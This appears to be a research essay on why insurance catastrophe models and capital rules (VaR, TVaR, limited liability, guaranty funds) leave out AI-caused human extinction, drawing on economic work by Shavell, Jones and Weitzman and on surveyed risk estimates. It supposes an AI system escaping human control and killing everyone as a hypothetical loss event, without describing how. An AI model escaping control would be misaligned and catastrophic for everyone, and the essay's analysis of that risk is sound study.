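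The physical harm family includes the misdirection of critical infrastructure and the design of biological agents, the closest the paper comes to the ways AI might kill very large numbers of people. Laux and colleagues treat them as sources of injury and property claims. They also supply a grid on which an insurer can mark whether each kind of policy it sells covers physical harm, excludes it or is unclear. The paper gives dollar amounts for some past incidents, such as a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. Unlike the coastal insurer's model, however, CyberCube's work does not yet estimate how often each kind of event would happen or what losses it would cause.

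The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four AI scenarios in September 2026: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. As described in Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026), the scenarios have neither sizes nor probabilities. The outage is the most likely of the four to produce many claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that dependence on a few large AI models was the clearest new problem, since one fault could hit many insurers' customers together. A market participant quoted by Artemis, a trade publication, said that existing cyber scenarios do not yet include such AI failure points, and that whether modellers should add them depends on how deeply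 companies build AI into their operations.

Lloyd's has been revising its Realistic Disaster Scenarios, the set events for which syndicates must estimate their losses. In most scenarios, losses before reinsurance may not exceed 80% of the syndicate's capital plus profit, and losses after reinsurance may not exceed 30%. Late in 2025 Lloyd's began to develop four new cyber scenarios, and it scheduled two trial collections of loss estimates for 2026 while the old scenarios stayed in use. Syndicates also report a 1-in-200 figure for all non-natural catastrophes. Under Lloyd's guidance for 2027, they report war and nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological exposures in a separate return. In May 2026, British supervisors ran a three-week exercise for insurers that simulated a market crash and a cyber event that disrupted manufacturing. The Lloyd's Market Association describes it as a "fire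 drill" to test how firms respond, not to validate their models.

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have also tried to measure disasters far larger than any insurance market could pay for. They modelled nine systemic scenarios, each at three levels of severity, and estimated the loss in world output over five years. Lloyd's reports an average loss of $3.5 trillion across the three levels for a cyber attack on a major payments system. For a pandemic, Lloyd's (2024) gives an average of $13.6 trillion and a worst case of $41.7 trillion, or 6.4% of world output.

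### Where an extinction event drops out

Suppose a modeller wanted to give the coastal insurer a sixth event, in which an AI system escapes human control and everyone dies.

To be modelled, human extinction caused by AI would first need a place in the catalogue, with an annual rate. Modellers can base a hurricane's rate on physics and a century of records, but they have neither for loss of control over AI. This doesn't fully explain the omission, because cyber modellers estimate the probability of a worst-case cloud outage without any record of one. The more important reason is that insurers pay for models of events that lead to claims, and human extinction would not lead to any. Neither CyberCube's six families nor AXA XL's four scenarios include it.

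If the modeller added the event anyway, with an invented chance of 0.1% a year, the damage curves would probably return zero, because they convert wind speed into building damage and people can die while their houses stand. If the modeller instead assumed that the event destroyed all 7,400 houses, each policy would pay its $200,000 limit and the program would record a loss of $1,480 million, the same as for storm E. The chance of a loss that size would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. The 1-in-200 loss would still be the $680 million from storm D, so a regulator using that level would require no more capital than before.

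Even the $1,480 million is a debt, and after human extinction no claimants, courts or investors would be left to settle it. The allowance for higher repair prices assumes that builders are still working and have more customers than they can serve. Verisk considers a catastrophe's cost final when the last claim closes, often a year or more after the event.

Policy limits don't cap the losses in the Lloyd's systemic scenarios, which measure lost output instead of claims, but these scenarios too depend on the economy continuing. Lloyd's *Research methodology* compares the world economy after a shock with its projected growth without the shock. If the $41.7 trillion loss in the worst pandemic is 6.4% of output, the projected total over the five years is about $650 trillion, and people still produce more than $600 trillion.

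### What insurers need from a model

Modellers can reasonably reply that a model of insured loss should leave out uninsured losses. In March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar caused about $12 billion of damage, of which insurers paid less than $100 million. If a model counted the full $12 billion as insured, it would overstate insurers' losses. Insurers would then hold capital against claims nobody could make, and their customers would pay for it. Four months later, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people. Few households there had flood cover, so families bore most of the $1.1 billion of damage to homes, and property models do not count the deaths.

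This reply seems right for an insurer setting its capital, even in the case of extinction, since extra capital would then help nobody. Problems arise when people use the model to answer wider questions. According to NAIC's primer, model output can help determine whether an insurer has enough capital to stay solvent in "a worst-case scenario". A director who hears that the company would survive its worst case could easily forget that the phrase covers only insured losses from events in the catalogue. People misunderstood the $7 billion hurricane in much the same way.

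Verisk estimates that an average year brings $171 billion of insured losses and more than $450 billion of economic losses. It publishes both figures so readers can see how much insurance leaves out. The published AI scenarios don't include an equivalent second figure.

The gap between modelled losses and actual harm from AI may also widen. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all have put them into use. If an exclusion holds up in court, the insurer's model should show a smaller loss from AI, and that figure will be correct for the insurer even if AI has become more dangerous.

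## What happens to a loss larger than the firm's capital?

When claims exceed an insurer's capital, the owners lose what they put into the firm and the claimants bear the rest of the loss. The owners lose the same amount whether the firm is short by one dollar or half a trillion, even if its catastrophe model is perfect.

### Limited liability and the insolvency put

Shareholders in a limited company can lose the money they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors can't take their houses or savings. Courts occasionally set this protection aside, for example by making a parent company pay for a subsidiary's wrongdoing. Limited liability lets thousands of strangers own a business together without vouching for one another, and insurers would struggle to raise billions of dollars without it.

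Limited liability also gives shareholders a valuable right called the insolvency put. A put option lets its holder sell something at a fixed price, however little it is worth by then. Shareholders in an insolvent company can similarly hand its remaining assets to the creditors and owe them nothing more.

Suppose an insurer has capital K and the year's claims come to L. The owners lose whichever is smaller. If L is larger than K, the claimants are underpaid by L − K, and the put saves the owners that amount. The value of the put is roughly the average shortfall over all possible years, ignoring interest and investors' dislike of risk.

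Policyholders supply the put option, usually without knowing it. *Solvency Measurement for Property-Liability Risk-Based Capital Applications*, an actuarial article, calls the average shortfall the "expected policyholder deficit" and shows that its present value equals that of an option the policyholders implicitly give away. Well-informed customers would pay less for a policy from a financially weak insurer, and the discount would cancel the owners' gain from the option. But few households read insurers' accounts, and a stranger whom a policyholder injures never had a chance to negotiate.

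### Two insurers with the same VaR

A hypothetical insurer has $1 billion of capital and, to simplify the arithmetic, collects no premiums. Its claims total zero in 99% of years, $1 billion in 0.6%, and a larger amount, X, in the remaining 0.4%.

| | X = $1.2 billion | X = $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% VaR | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 99% TVaR | $1.08 billion | $200.6 billion |
| Average claims per year | $10.8 million | $2,006 million |
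| Owners' average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average unpaid claims per year | $0.8 million | $1,996 million |

Claims stay at or below $1 billion in 99.6% of years, so the 99.5% VaR is $1 billion however large X is. A regulator using that measure would find both insurers fully capitalised. If the chance of X were 0.6% instead of 0.4%, the VaR would be X.

The owners have no financial reason to care about X either. In both columns, they lose $1 billion in 1% of years, an average of $10 million a year. If the second portfolio brought in $1 million a year more in premiums, they would be better off choosing it, even though average claims would rise by about $2 billion.

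When a firm fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as their capital. That gives them a reason to avoid ruin, but no reason to care how far a loss exceeds the firm's capital. This insurer loses all its capital in 1% of years whether the excess is small or large.

TVaR does depend on X. The worst 1% of years consists of the 0.6% that cost $1 billion and the 0.4% that cost X, so with X at $500 billion the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 500 = $200.6 billion. A small insurer could not hold that much capital. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so six such firms would need more than the whole industry has. If investors wanted an extra 6% a year on the additional $199.6 billion, the capital would cost about $12 billion a year, to cover claims averaging $2 billion a year.

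Even then the insurer would fail in its worst year, because TVaR is an average. A firm with $200.6 billion would leave $299.4 billion of the $500 billion loss unpaid. A regulator could instead cap average unpaid claims (the expected policyholder deficit) at, say, 1% of average claims, but the insurer would then need about $495 billion. There is no agreed way to choose such a level. Butsic (2013), in *An Economic Basis for Property-Casualty Insurance Risk-Based Capital Measures*, found no published analytical method for setting VaR or the expected policyholder deficit at a level consistent with economic principles.

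A regulator who applied TVaR here would effectively ban the business, because the insurer would have to stop selling the cover that produced the $500 billion loss. That would protect customers from relying on cover the insurer couldn't pay out on, but the storm or software failure behind the loss could still happen.

The invented insurer is an extreme example, because it owes 500 times its capital in its worst year. Real insurers also promise far more than they hold, because they don't expect everyone to claim at once. Trout roughly estimates that US property and casualty insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion in all, or about 27 to 41 times the industry's surplus. The same arithmetic applies, with a smaller effect, to any firm whose worst loss exceeds what it owns.

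### Managers who work to a limit

The portfolios so far have been fixed, but a manager can rearrange one to meet a VaR limit. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out the best way to do this.

In the model, a manager invests a sum for a fixed period and wants to end with as much as possible, though each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The limit caps the chance of ending below a set floor at a stated probability. The manager can buy protection against any outcome, but protection against a deep crash costs the most per dollar of payout, because that is when everybody wants money.

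The cheapest way to satisfy the limit is to buy protection against moderately bad outcomes but not the worst ones. If the limit allows a 1% chance of falling below the floor, the manager leaves the worst 1% of outcomes uncovered. Paying for the protection also leaves less money in those outcomes.

In one of Basak and Shapiro's settings, a manager starts the year with $100 million, and the VaR limit allows a 1% chance of ending with less than $90 million. Without the limit, their formulas give the manager a 28% chance of ending below $90 million, and about $45 million at the threshold of the worst 1% of outcomes. With the limit, the chance of ending below $90 million falls to 1%, but the manager has only about $40 million at that threshold and about 11% less than the unconstrained manager in every worse outcome.

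Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected size of losses below the floor, not just their probability. A manager under that rule buys some protection even against the worst outcomes, and has more wealth left in them than a manager with no limit.

The result depends on its assumptions. Basak and Shapiro assume that every kind of protection can be bought, that prices never jump and that the limit is checked only against the final result. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added price jumps, and the manager in their model moved toward insuring every outcome, which eased the problem. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) describes an earlier study by Cuoco and colleagues in which a continuously checked limit reduced risk-taking throughout. Trading firms check their limits at least daily, but recalculation under Solvency II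 is mostly annual, which is closer to Basak and Shapiro's model.

Basak and Shapiro's manager also bears every dollar of loss, with no put to limit it. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied a trader who cares little about further losses once losses are large enough. They consider this rational for someone who would lose only a job and perhaps a reputation, even if the loss destroyed the bank. They found that in many standard market models, such a trader is just as well off with a TVaR limit as without one.

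Suppose a bank caps a trader's 99% TVaR, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, at $10 million. The trader can sell protection that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the bank $100 million, which gives a TVaR of $10 million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion gives the same TVaR, as does a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 billion. Buyers usually pay more, per dollar of expected loss, for protection against the worst events, so the trader earns more by selling protection against rarer, larger losses and stays within the limit.

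One weak point of this argument is its assumption that buyers trust the bank to pay $10 billion. Armstrong and colleagues also found that a strict enough limit, checked continuously, restrains a trader who can only buy and sell ordinary assets. The limit fails again once the trader can use derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when some event happens. Insurance policies work in much the same way, so the result for derivatives is probably the relevant one for insurers.

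Armstrong and Brigo suggest a limit that gives each further dollar of loss more weight than the last. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) proposes something similar. Such a limit would penalise a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion more heavily than a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 million.

### Parties with too little to lose

An insurer's customers choose their insurer, but people who live beside a dangerous plant may have no dealings with its owner. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) asked how carefully an owner will behave when an accident could cost the neighbours more than the owner has. Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof, because the owner can't pay all the damages a court might award.

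Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and that if the utility spends x million dollars a year on care, the annual chance of an accident is 1% ÷ (1 + x). With no spending, expected harm is $100 million a year. Spending $9 million a year cuts the chance to 0.1% and expected harm to $10 million, for a total annual cost of $19 million, the lowest possible.

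The owners calculate differently because they can lose at most $100 million. With no spending, they expect to lose 1% of that, or $1 million a year. The first million dollars spent on care would halve the risk but save them only $500,000, so they spend nothing.

Society wants to minimise x + p(x)ℓ, where x is spending on precaution, p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the harm. An owner who is indifferent to risk minimises x + p(x)y, where y is the owner's assets. The two answers differ whenever y is smaller than ℓ.

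The owners may also build a plant that isn't worth building. If nuclear power saved the utility $15 million a year over coal, the savings wouldn't cover the plant's $19 million cost, even with ideal care. But the owners would build it anyway, because they would weigh the $15 million against their own expected loss of $1 million.

How much the owner spends on care also depends on the legal rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which the owner pays for any accident. Under a negligence rule, an owner who takes proper care, which here means spending the full $9 million, owes nothing. With these numbers, an owner with assets of more than $2.5 billion, only a quarter of the possible harm, would take full care under negligence. Under strict liability, an owner with exactly $2.5 billion would spend only $4 million.

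Judgment-proof parties also have little reason to buy insurance. Shavell describes someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If this person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. An owner who is indifferent to risk would buy no cover voluntarily, though governments can make it compulsory.

Shavell's model assumes that accidents come in one size, that everyone knows the odds, that courts always find the right defendant, and that the injurer is a person who cares only about present wealth. Shavell (2005) adds that many, but not all, of the model's conclusions should carry over to firms. One objection is that a bankrupt owner would have lost the money spent on care to the victims anyway, so care is cheaper than it looks. This hardly matters for rare accidents. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the discount is about one cent in the dollar.

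Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, says empirical studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence of the effect, but he doubts that it is the main problem with the largest AI developers. In 2025 he concluded that a $20 billion liability would be very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, though it might well bankrupt several start-ups.

He chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the damages, so a firm that can pay $20 billion could still be unable to pay for a pandemic that began with its model, and no firm could pay for human extinction.

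### Where the unpaid loss goes

If the hypothetical insurer has its worst year, its customers file claims with a liquidator, who divides the remaining assets among them. If those assets total $1 billion, a household with a $100,000 claim eventually gets about $83,000 when claims total $1.2 billion, and $200 when they total $500 billion.

In the United States, the household can then turn to a guaranty fund. PropertyCasualty360's *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Risks in Umbrella and Excess Liability Insurance* (2026) describes these funds as state-created bodies that give limited protection to policyholders of failed insurers. Many businesses can't use them. In Illinois, for example, a fund won't pay policyholders worth more than $25 million, according to an article in the National Law Review.

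The money comes mostly from levies on insurers still in business, and state laws commonly cap the levy at 1% or 2% of premiums a year. The system can handle sums like the roughly $400 million left unpaid after Hurricane Andrew. The $500 billion loss would leave $499 billion unpaid. US property and casualty insurers collect about $0.9 trillion a year in premiums, so even a nationwide 2% levy would take about 28 years to raise that much.

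*A Proposal for a Tort Remedy for Insureds of Insolvent Insurers*, an older law article by Giesel, found that no court had ever held brokers or reinsurers responsible for monitoring an insurer's solvency, or let a policyholder recover from the state after an insurer failed. Buyers and other insurers therefore do some of the monitoring themselves. PropertyCasualty360 reports that insurers selling umbrella cover, which pays above the limits of a customer's other policies, now routinely ask for the current financial ratings of the insurers that issued those policies.

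Governments usually step in after a large enough disaster, whatever the law requires. Trout notes that no government can credibly promise not to, and that firms and households that expect a rescue take less care. Economists call this "charity hazard". The state may charge for its backstop in advance, or pay afterwards by taxing people the disaster spared or borrowing against future taxes.

Each of these steps passes the loss to a larger group, from the owners to the claimants, then to other insurers and their customers, then to taxpayers. Human extinction would leave no larger group to pass the loss to.

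By these measures, an insurer facing extinction is safer than one facing a bad storm. Suppose everyone dies in the invented insurer's worst 0.4% of years. Claims in those years are zero, because nobody files any. The 99.5% VaR is still $1 billion, but the 99% TVaR falls from $1.08 billion, its value when X was $1.2 billion, to $0.6 billion. Average unpaid claims fall from $0.8 million to zero.

An actuary could avoid this by assigning a dollar value to extinction, but the owners' financial loss would still stop at $1 billion.

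### Would it be enough that the owners die too?

Some people think these incentives matter less for extinction than for any other disaster. After an ordinary catastrophe, limited liability protects the shareholders' savings and the chief executive can find another job, but extinction would kill them along with everyone else.

This argument has some merit, just as air passengers are right to take some comfort from having the pilot on board. Extinction would also kill managers who had already retired, which answers the common complaint that managers neglect rare accidents because they hold their posts for only a few years and the accidents will probably happen after they leave.

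But a life is also a limited stake. A purely selfish founder would lose one life in either a car crash or human extinction, and so has no reason to treat extinction as worse. Suppose a project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone and will make its founder a billionaire. Plenty of people would accept that risk to themselves for that money, and mountaineers accept worse odds without being paid. Everyone else faces the same risk, which amounts to more than eight million expected deaths, and may get only a better chatbot in return.

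The pilot differs from the founder because pilots don't usually earn a fortune by flying dangerously. A small shareholder who gains $50 from the project through a pension fund would probably turn it down, but doesn't make the decision. Many founders care about other people, and this may well restrain them, but the public is then relying on their character rather than their stake in the outcome.

Competition weakens the argument further. Suppose two AI companies are each run by a founder who would give up the lead only to cut their own risk of death by at least half a percentage point. If both race ahead, the chance of extinction is 1%. If one stops and the other continues, it is 0.9%. If both stop, it is 0.2%. Stopping alone cuts a founder's risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so neither stops, although both would be willing to stop together.

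Self-preservation could work if both founders agreed to stop and each could see what the other was doing. Once both companies had stopped, a founder who started again would raise their own risk from 0.2% to 0.9%, and so would be worse off under these assumptions. The agreement could therefore hold without a court or a fine. This would be much harder with ten companies in several countries.

People also disagree about the odds, and Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the risk. If ten founders make honest guesses that are right on average, the one with the lowest guess will push ahead fastest. That founder may value staying alive as much as anyone but think the danger is small.

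Running out of money is a more immediate worry for start-ups. Trout's 2025 article describes work by the economists Evans and Gilpatric on firms that can fail through either a costly accident or poor profits. When accidents are the greater threat, firms may take more care than is efficient, but when poor profits are the greater threat, they take less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are more threatened by poor profits, because investors may abandon a company that falls behind.

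Public statements by AI leaders are some evidence of whether fear for their own lives is enough to restrain them. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and a warning by Sam Altman of OpenAI that the worst case is "lights out" for humanity. Both companies went on building more powerful systems. Their leaders may have judged that the benefits were worth the risk, or that less careful rivals would build the systems anyway. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should get more priority.

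## Would a longer horizon or a larger loss figure bring extinction into view?

Human extinction drops out of an insurer's figures because nobody would file a claim. There are two obvious ways to include it. A regulator could consider events rarer than one year in two hundred, in case that horizon is too short to capture extinction. Or a modeller could replace the missing claims with a dollar value for the lives lost.

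### How likely people think it is

The 1-in-200 standard covers any event with at least a 0.5% chance of happening in a year, which at a constant rate is a 4.9% chance over a decade. A probability P over T years corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), so a 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or 1 in 95. Insurers routinely hold capital against storms rarer than a 1-in-95-year event.

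Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave an estimate of this size in September 2026, when he publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as putting the risk of all humans dying at ">10% within the next decade". His figure is unusually easy to use because it specifies both the outcome and the time frame.

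Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is harder to use because it comes with no date and his wording does not have to mean extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives his full wording as a chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) nevertheless describes the range as his probability that AI destroys humanity. Even on that reading, 10% would pass the 0.5% mark only if it covered 21 years or less, and 25% only if it covered 57 years or less.

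Surveys and forecasting panels give lower numbers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the chance of AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. That question set no time limit either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for a version limited to the next 100 years.

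The newest panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collected forecasts in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes its question about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Most people could survive such a catastrophe. The experts gave separate forecasts for a world where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and one where it matches or beats the best humans at nearly everything.

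*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 forecasters and AI specialists who already disagreed about the risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

| Who | What the number refers to | Estimate | As a constant annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 95 |
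| Amodei | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25%, no date | Unknown |
| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5%, no date | Unknown |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | The same, within 100 years | 14.4% | 1 in 640 |
| Median expert, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | 1 in 450 to 1 in 700 |
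| Median expert, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 | 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 5,600 |
| Worried group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 1 in 340 |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 1 in 62,000 |

Rarity is enough to explain why capital standards leave out extinction if the sceptical group's estimate is right, but not if Hubinger's is. Most of the estimates in between are too low for a 1-in-200 standard to cover but high enough for the 1-in-1,000 level that European rules have used for banks.

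Estimates depend heavily on who gives them. People who came to a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started, which mostly reflects who attends such events. Hubinger works on AI safety and may have chosen the job because he was worried, though he also sees models before the public does.

### What a longer horizon would change

Hubinger doesn't think the risk is spread evenly over the ten years. He considers current models a low risk and worries about superintelligence built by AI systems that help to design their successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. If the whole 10% fell in the second half of the decade, a ten-year test would show it immediately, but a one-year test would show no risk for five years and then about 2.1% a year. By the time the risk appeared in the one-year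 test, the developers might already have built the system that causes the disaster.

A longer period would help a planner notice a risk like AI extinction, though it makes little difference for storms, whose annual chance barely changes. Raising the confidence level from one year in 200 to one in 1,000 would help under the middle estimates.

Neither change would usefully affect an insurer's capital. A row for extinction in the loss table would still contain zero claims. A regulator could instead count extinction as a failure of the firm, which it literally is. But if the chance of extinction is 1.05% a year, no insurer can have a 99.5% chance of surviving the year, so every firm would break the rule and raising capital would not help.

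### Why 0.5% a year is too much for something irreplaceable

Regulators based the 0.5% level on the failure rate of reasonably sound companies, and they can tolerate it because other companies take over when one fails. If 200 insurers each ran this risk every year, about 44 would fail within 50 years, but households could still buy insurance.

At the same rate of 0.5% a year, a single irreplaceable thing has a 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%, chance of being gone after 50 years, and a 63% chance after 200. The arithmetic is the same as for the insurers, but there is no second one to carry on, so the 22% is the chance of having nothing left.

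In mathematics, an absorbing state is a condition that a process can enter but never leave. Death is one for a person, and bankruptcy is close to one for a firm. Actuaries have studied bankruptcy for more than a century in ruin theory, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began in 1903 and Harald Cramér later developed.

In the classical model, an insurer starts with capital u, collects premiums at a steady rate c and pays claims that arrive at random. Its capital at time t is u + ct − S(t), where S(t) is the total of claims so far. The insurer is ruined when its capital first falls below zero, and the model is used to find the probability that this happens, with no time limit.

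If claims follow an exponential distribution with average size μ, and premiums exceed expected claims by a fraction θ, the answer has a simple form:

Chance of ruin = (1 ÷ (1 + θ)) × e^(−θu ÷ ((1 + θ)μ))

An insurer whose average claim is $1 million and whose premiums are 10% above expected claims would have about a 15% chance of eventual ruin with $20 million of starting capital, and just under 1% with $50 million. If its premiums only equaled expected claims, it would be certain to be ruined eventually, whatever its starting capital.

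An insurer can survive indefinitely in this model only because its profits accumulate and make each year safer than the last. If its owners take out everything above a fixed level as dividends, ruin becomes certain again. In general, indefinite survival is possible only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. A constant risk of 1% a year makes disaster certain eventually. But if the risk is 1% a year for a decade and then halves every decade, the chance that disaster ever happens is about 18%.

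This is a reason to care whether extinction risk from AI is temporary or permanent. An insurer can lower its chance of ruin by holding more capital, charging more or buying reinsurance, but the only thing that helps with extinction is making it less likely.

None of this means that the acceptable risk is zero. People have only one life each, yet they drive and have surgery, and a technology that cured diseases would save lives. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) recalls a surprising finding from his earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, it can be worth accepting fairly large one-time risks of killing everyone. A failure rate borrowed from the bond market doesn't settle how to weigh those benefits and harms to everybody.

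### Putting a price on eight billion lives

Governments put a dollar figure, called the value of a statistical life, on preventing one death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and US agencies use roughly that figure.

Multiplying the US figure of $10 million by eight billion people gives $80,000 trillion. World output is roughly $130 trillion a year, judging by the Lloyd's pandemic scenario in an earlier section, so this is about 600 years of output. The US figure is high for most of the world, because people with less money can pay less to avoid danger. But $10 million is about 118 times US output per person, and if every country used that multiple of its own output per person, the total would still be 118 years of world output, or about $15,000 trillion. This method assigns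 a lower value to lives in poorer countries, which many would find objectionable.

A modeller could add extinction to the coastal insurer's loss table as a loss of $80,000 trillion. If extinction has a 1 in 700 chance each year, the 99.5% VaR stays at $700 million, but the TVaR, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, rises from $1,020 million to about $23,000 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 95, the VaR itself becomes $80,000 trillion.

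The capital requirement either stays the same or becomes larger than an insurer could raise, depending on the risk measure and the probability assigned to extinction. Even if an insurer could raise the money, capital consists mostly of shares, bonds and deposits, which are claims on what other people will produce and repay. Those claims would be worthless in the year of an extinction, when the insurer needed them.

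The value of a statistical life describes what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. It can't be applied to certain death, since hardly anyone has $10 million to pay, and it was never meant to put a loss figure on extinction. It is better suited to deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death by a value of $10 million per life to get $100,000, more than the $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. People would not pay that in a single year, but the risk he has in mind would arrive once in the next ten or twenty years, so they could spread the cost. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

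His model has one representative person who chooses each year between consuming and paying to reduce the risk. In the baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% with no spending, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The danger arrives after ten years. The person cares only about their own life and values their remaining years at about 180 years of consumption.

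The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the risk starts at 0.5%, and 23.2% if it starts at 2%. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

Jones chose these inputs himself, since nobody has measured them. He therefore ran the model 10 million times, with the starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and a similarly wide range for how well spending works. On average, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. The best share was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it in those 33%.

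The weakest part of the calculation is Jones's assumption about how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody knows. The person in his model also bears the whole loss and can decide for everyone. An AI company can lose only what it has, so its shareholders would not choose to spend anything like 15.8% given the same numbers. Jones describes the effects of AI labs' decisions on everyone else as huge and asks whether governments should tax computer chips to pay for safety research.

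### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones's result depends on the value he puts on a life, and some economists think there may be no reliable figure for the very worst outcomes. Weitzman (2008) proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The paper appeared in a journal in 2009 and started a long argument about how economists should treat catastrophes.

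Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a standard version with a risk-aversion parameter of 2, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level values an extra dollar 100 times as much. To calculate how much society should give up today for a guaranteed extra dollar of consumption in the future, they multiply the value of an extra dollar in each possible future by that future's probability and add up the results.

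This sum is finite only if the probabilities fall fast enough. If each further tenfold drop in consumption is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, each step adds a tenth as much as the last, and the total levels off. If each tenfold drop is only ten times less likely, each step adds ten times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit.

Weitzman argued that the second pattern is hard to rule out. He supposed that the logarithm of consumption growth follows a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, whose spread has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. The true spread might be much larger than those observations suggest. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a fatter tail. The probability of a disaster then falls as a power of its size, while the value of an extra dollar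 rises exponentially. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the sum is infinite for any finite amount of data.

Because an infinite answer is useless, Weitzman put a floor under consumption at the level where people die. The floor depends on λ, which measures how highly society values its own survival compared with today's consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + λ) of today's consumption. If λ is 100, about right for a single person's life, the floor is roughly 1% of today's consumption. If λ is 1,000, it is roughly 0.1%. Under the theorem, the amount society should give up today grows without limit as λ does.

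Capping the loss therefore helps less than it might seem to. A cap gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on where the analyst sets the cap, and Weitzman thought the value of a civilisation was probably much higher than 100 and otherwise unknown.

The theorem needs three assumptions. People must remain averse to risk however poor they become, the data and prior knowledge must not rule out a very wide spread of outcomes, and there must be no known limit on the damage. Weitzman thought these held for only a few dangers. He listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen candidates, alongside asteroids and engineered organisms. He judged climate change the most worrying, but admitted that this was little more than intuition.

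Weitzman's reasons are still a useful test. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to establish that the odds are very small. Genetically modified crops would have to compete with wild plants shaped by millions of years of natural selection. Loss of control over AI has no comparable historical record or natural testing, so by Weitzman's criteria it belongs closer to climate change.

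### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, agreed that the theorem was a useful warning but thought its conditions were very strong. He imagined a killer asteroid that engineers could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility has no floor, as in Weitzman's kind of utility function, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus 1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, and Nordhaus thought it sensible to assume that the worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely so.

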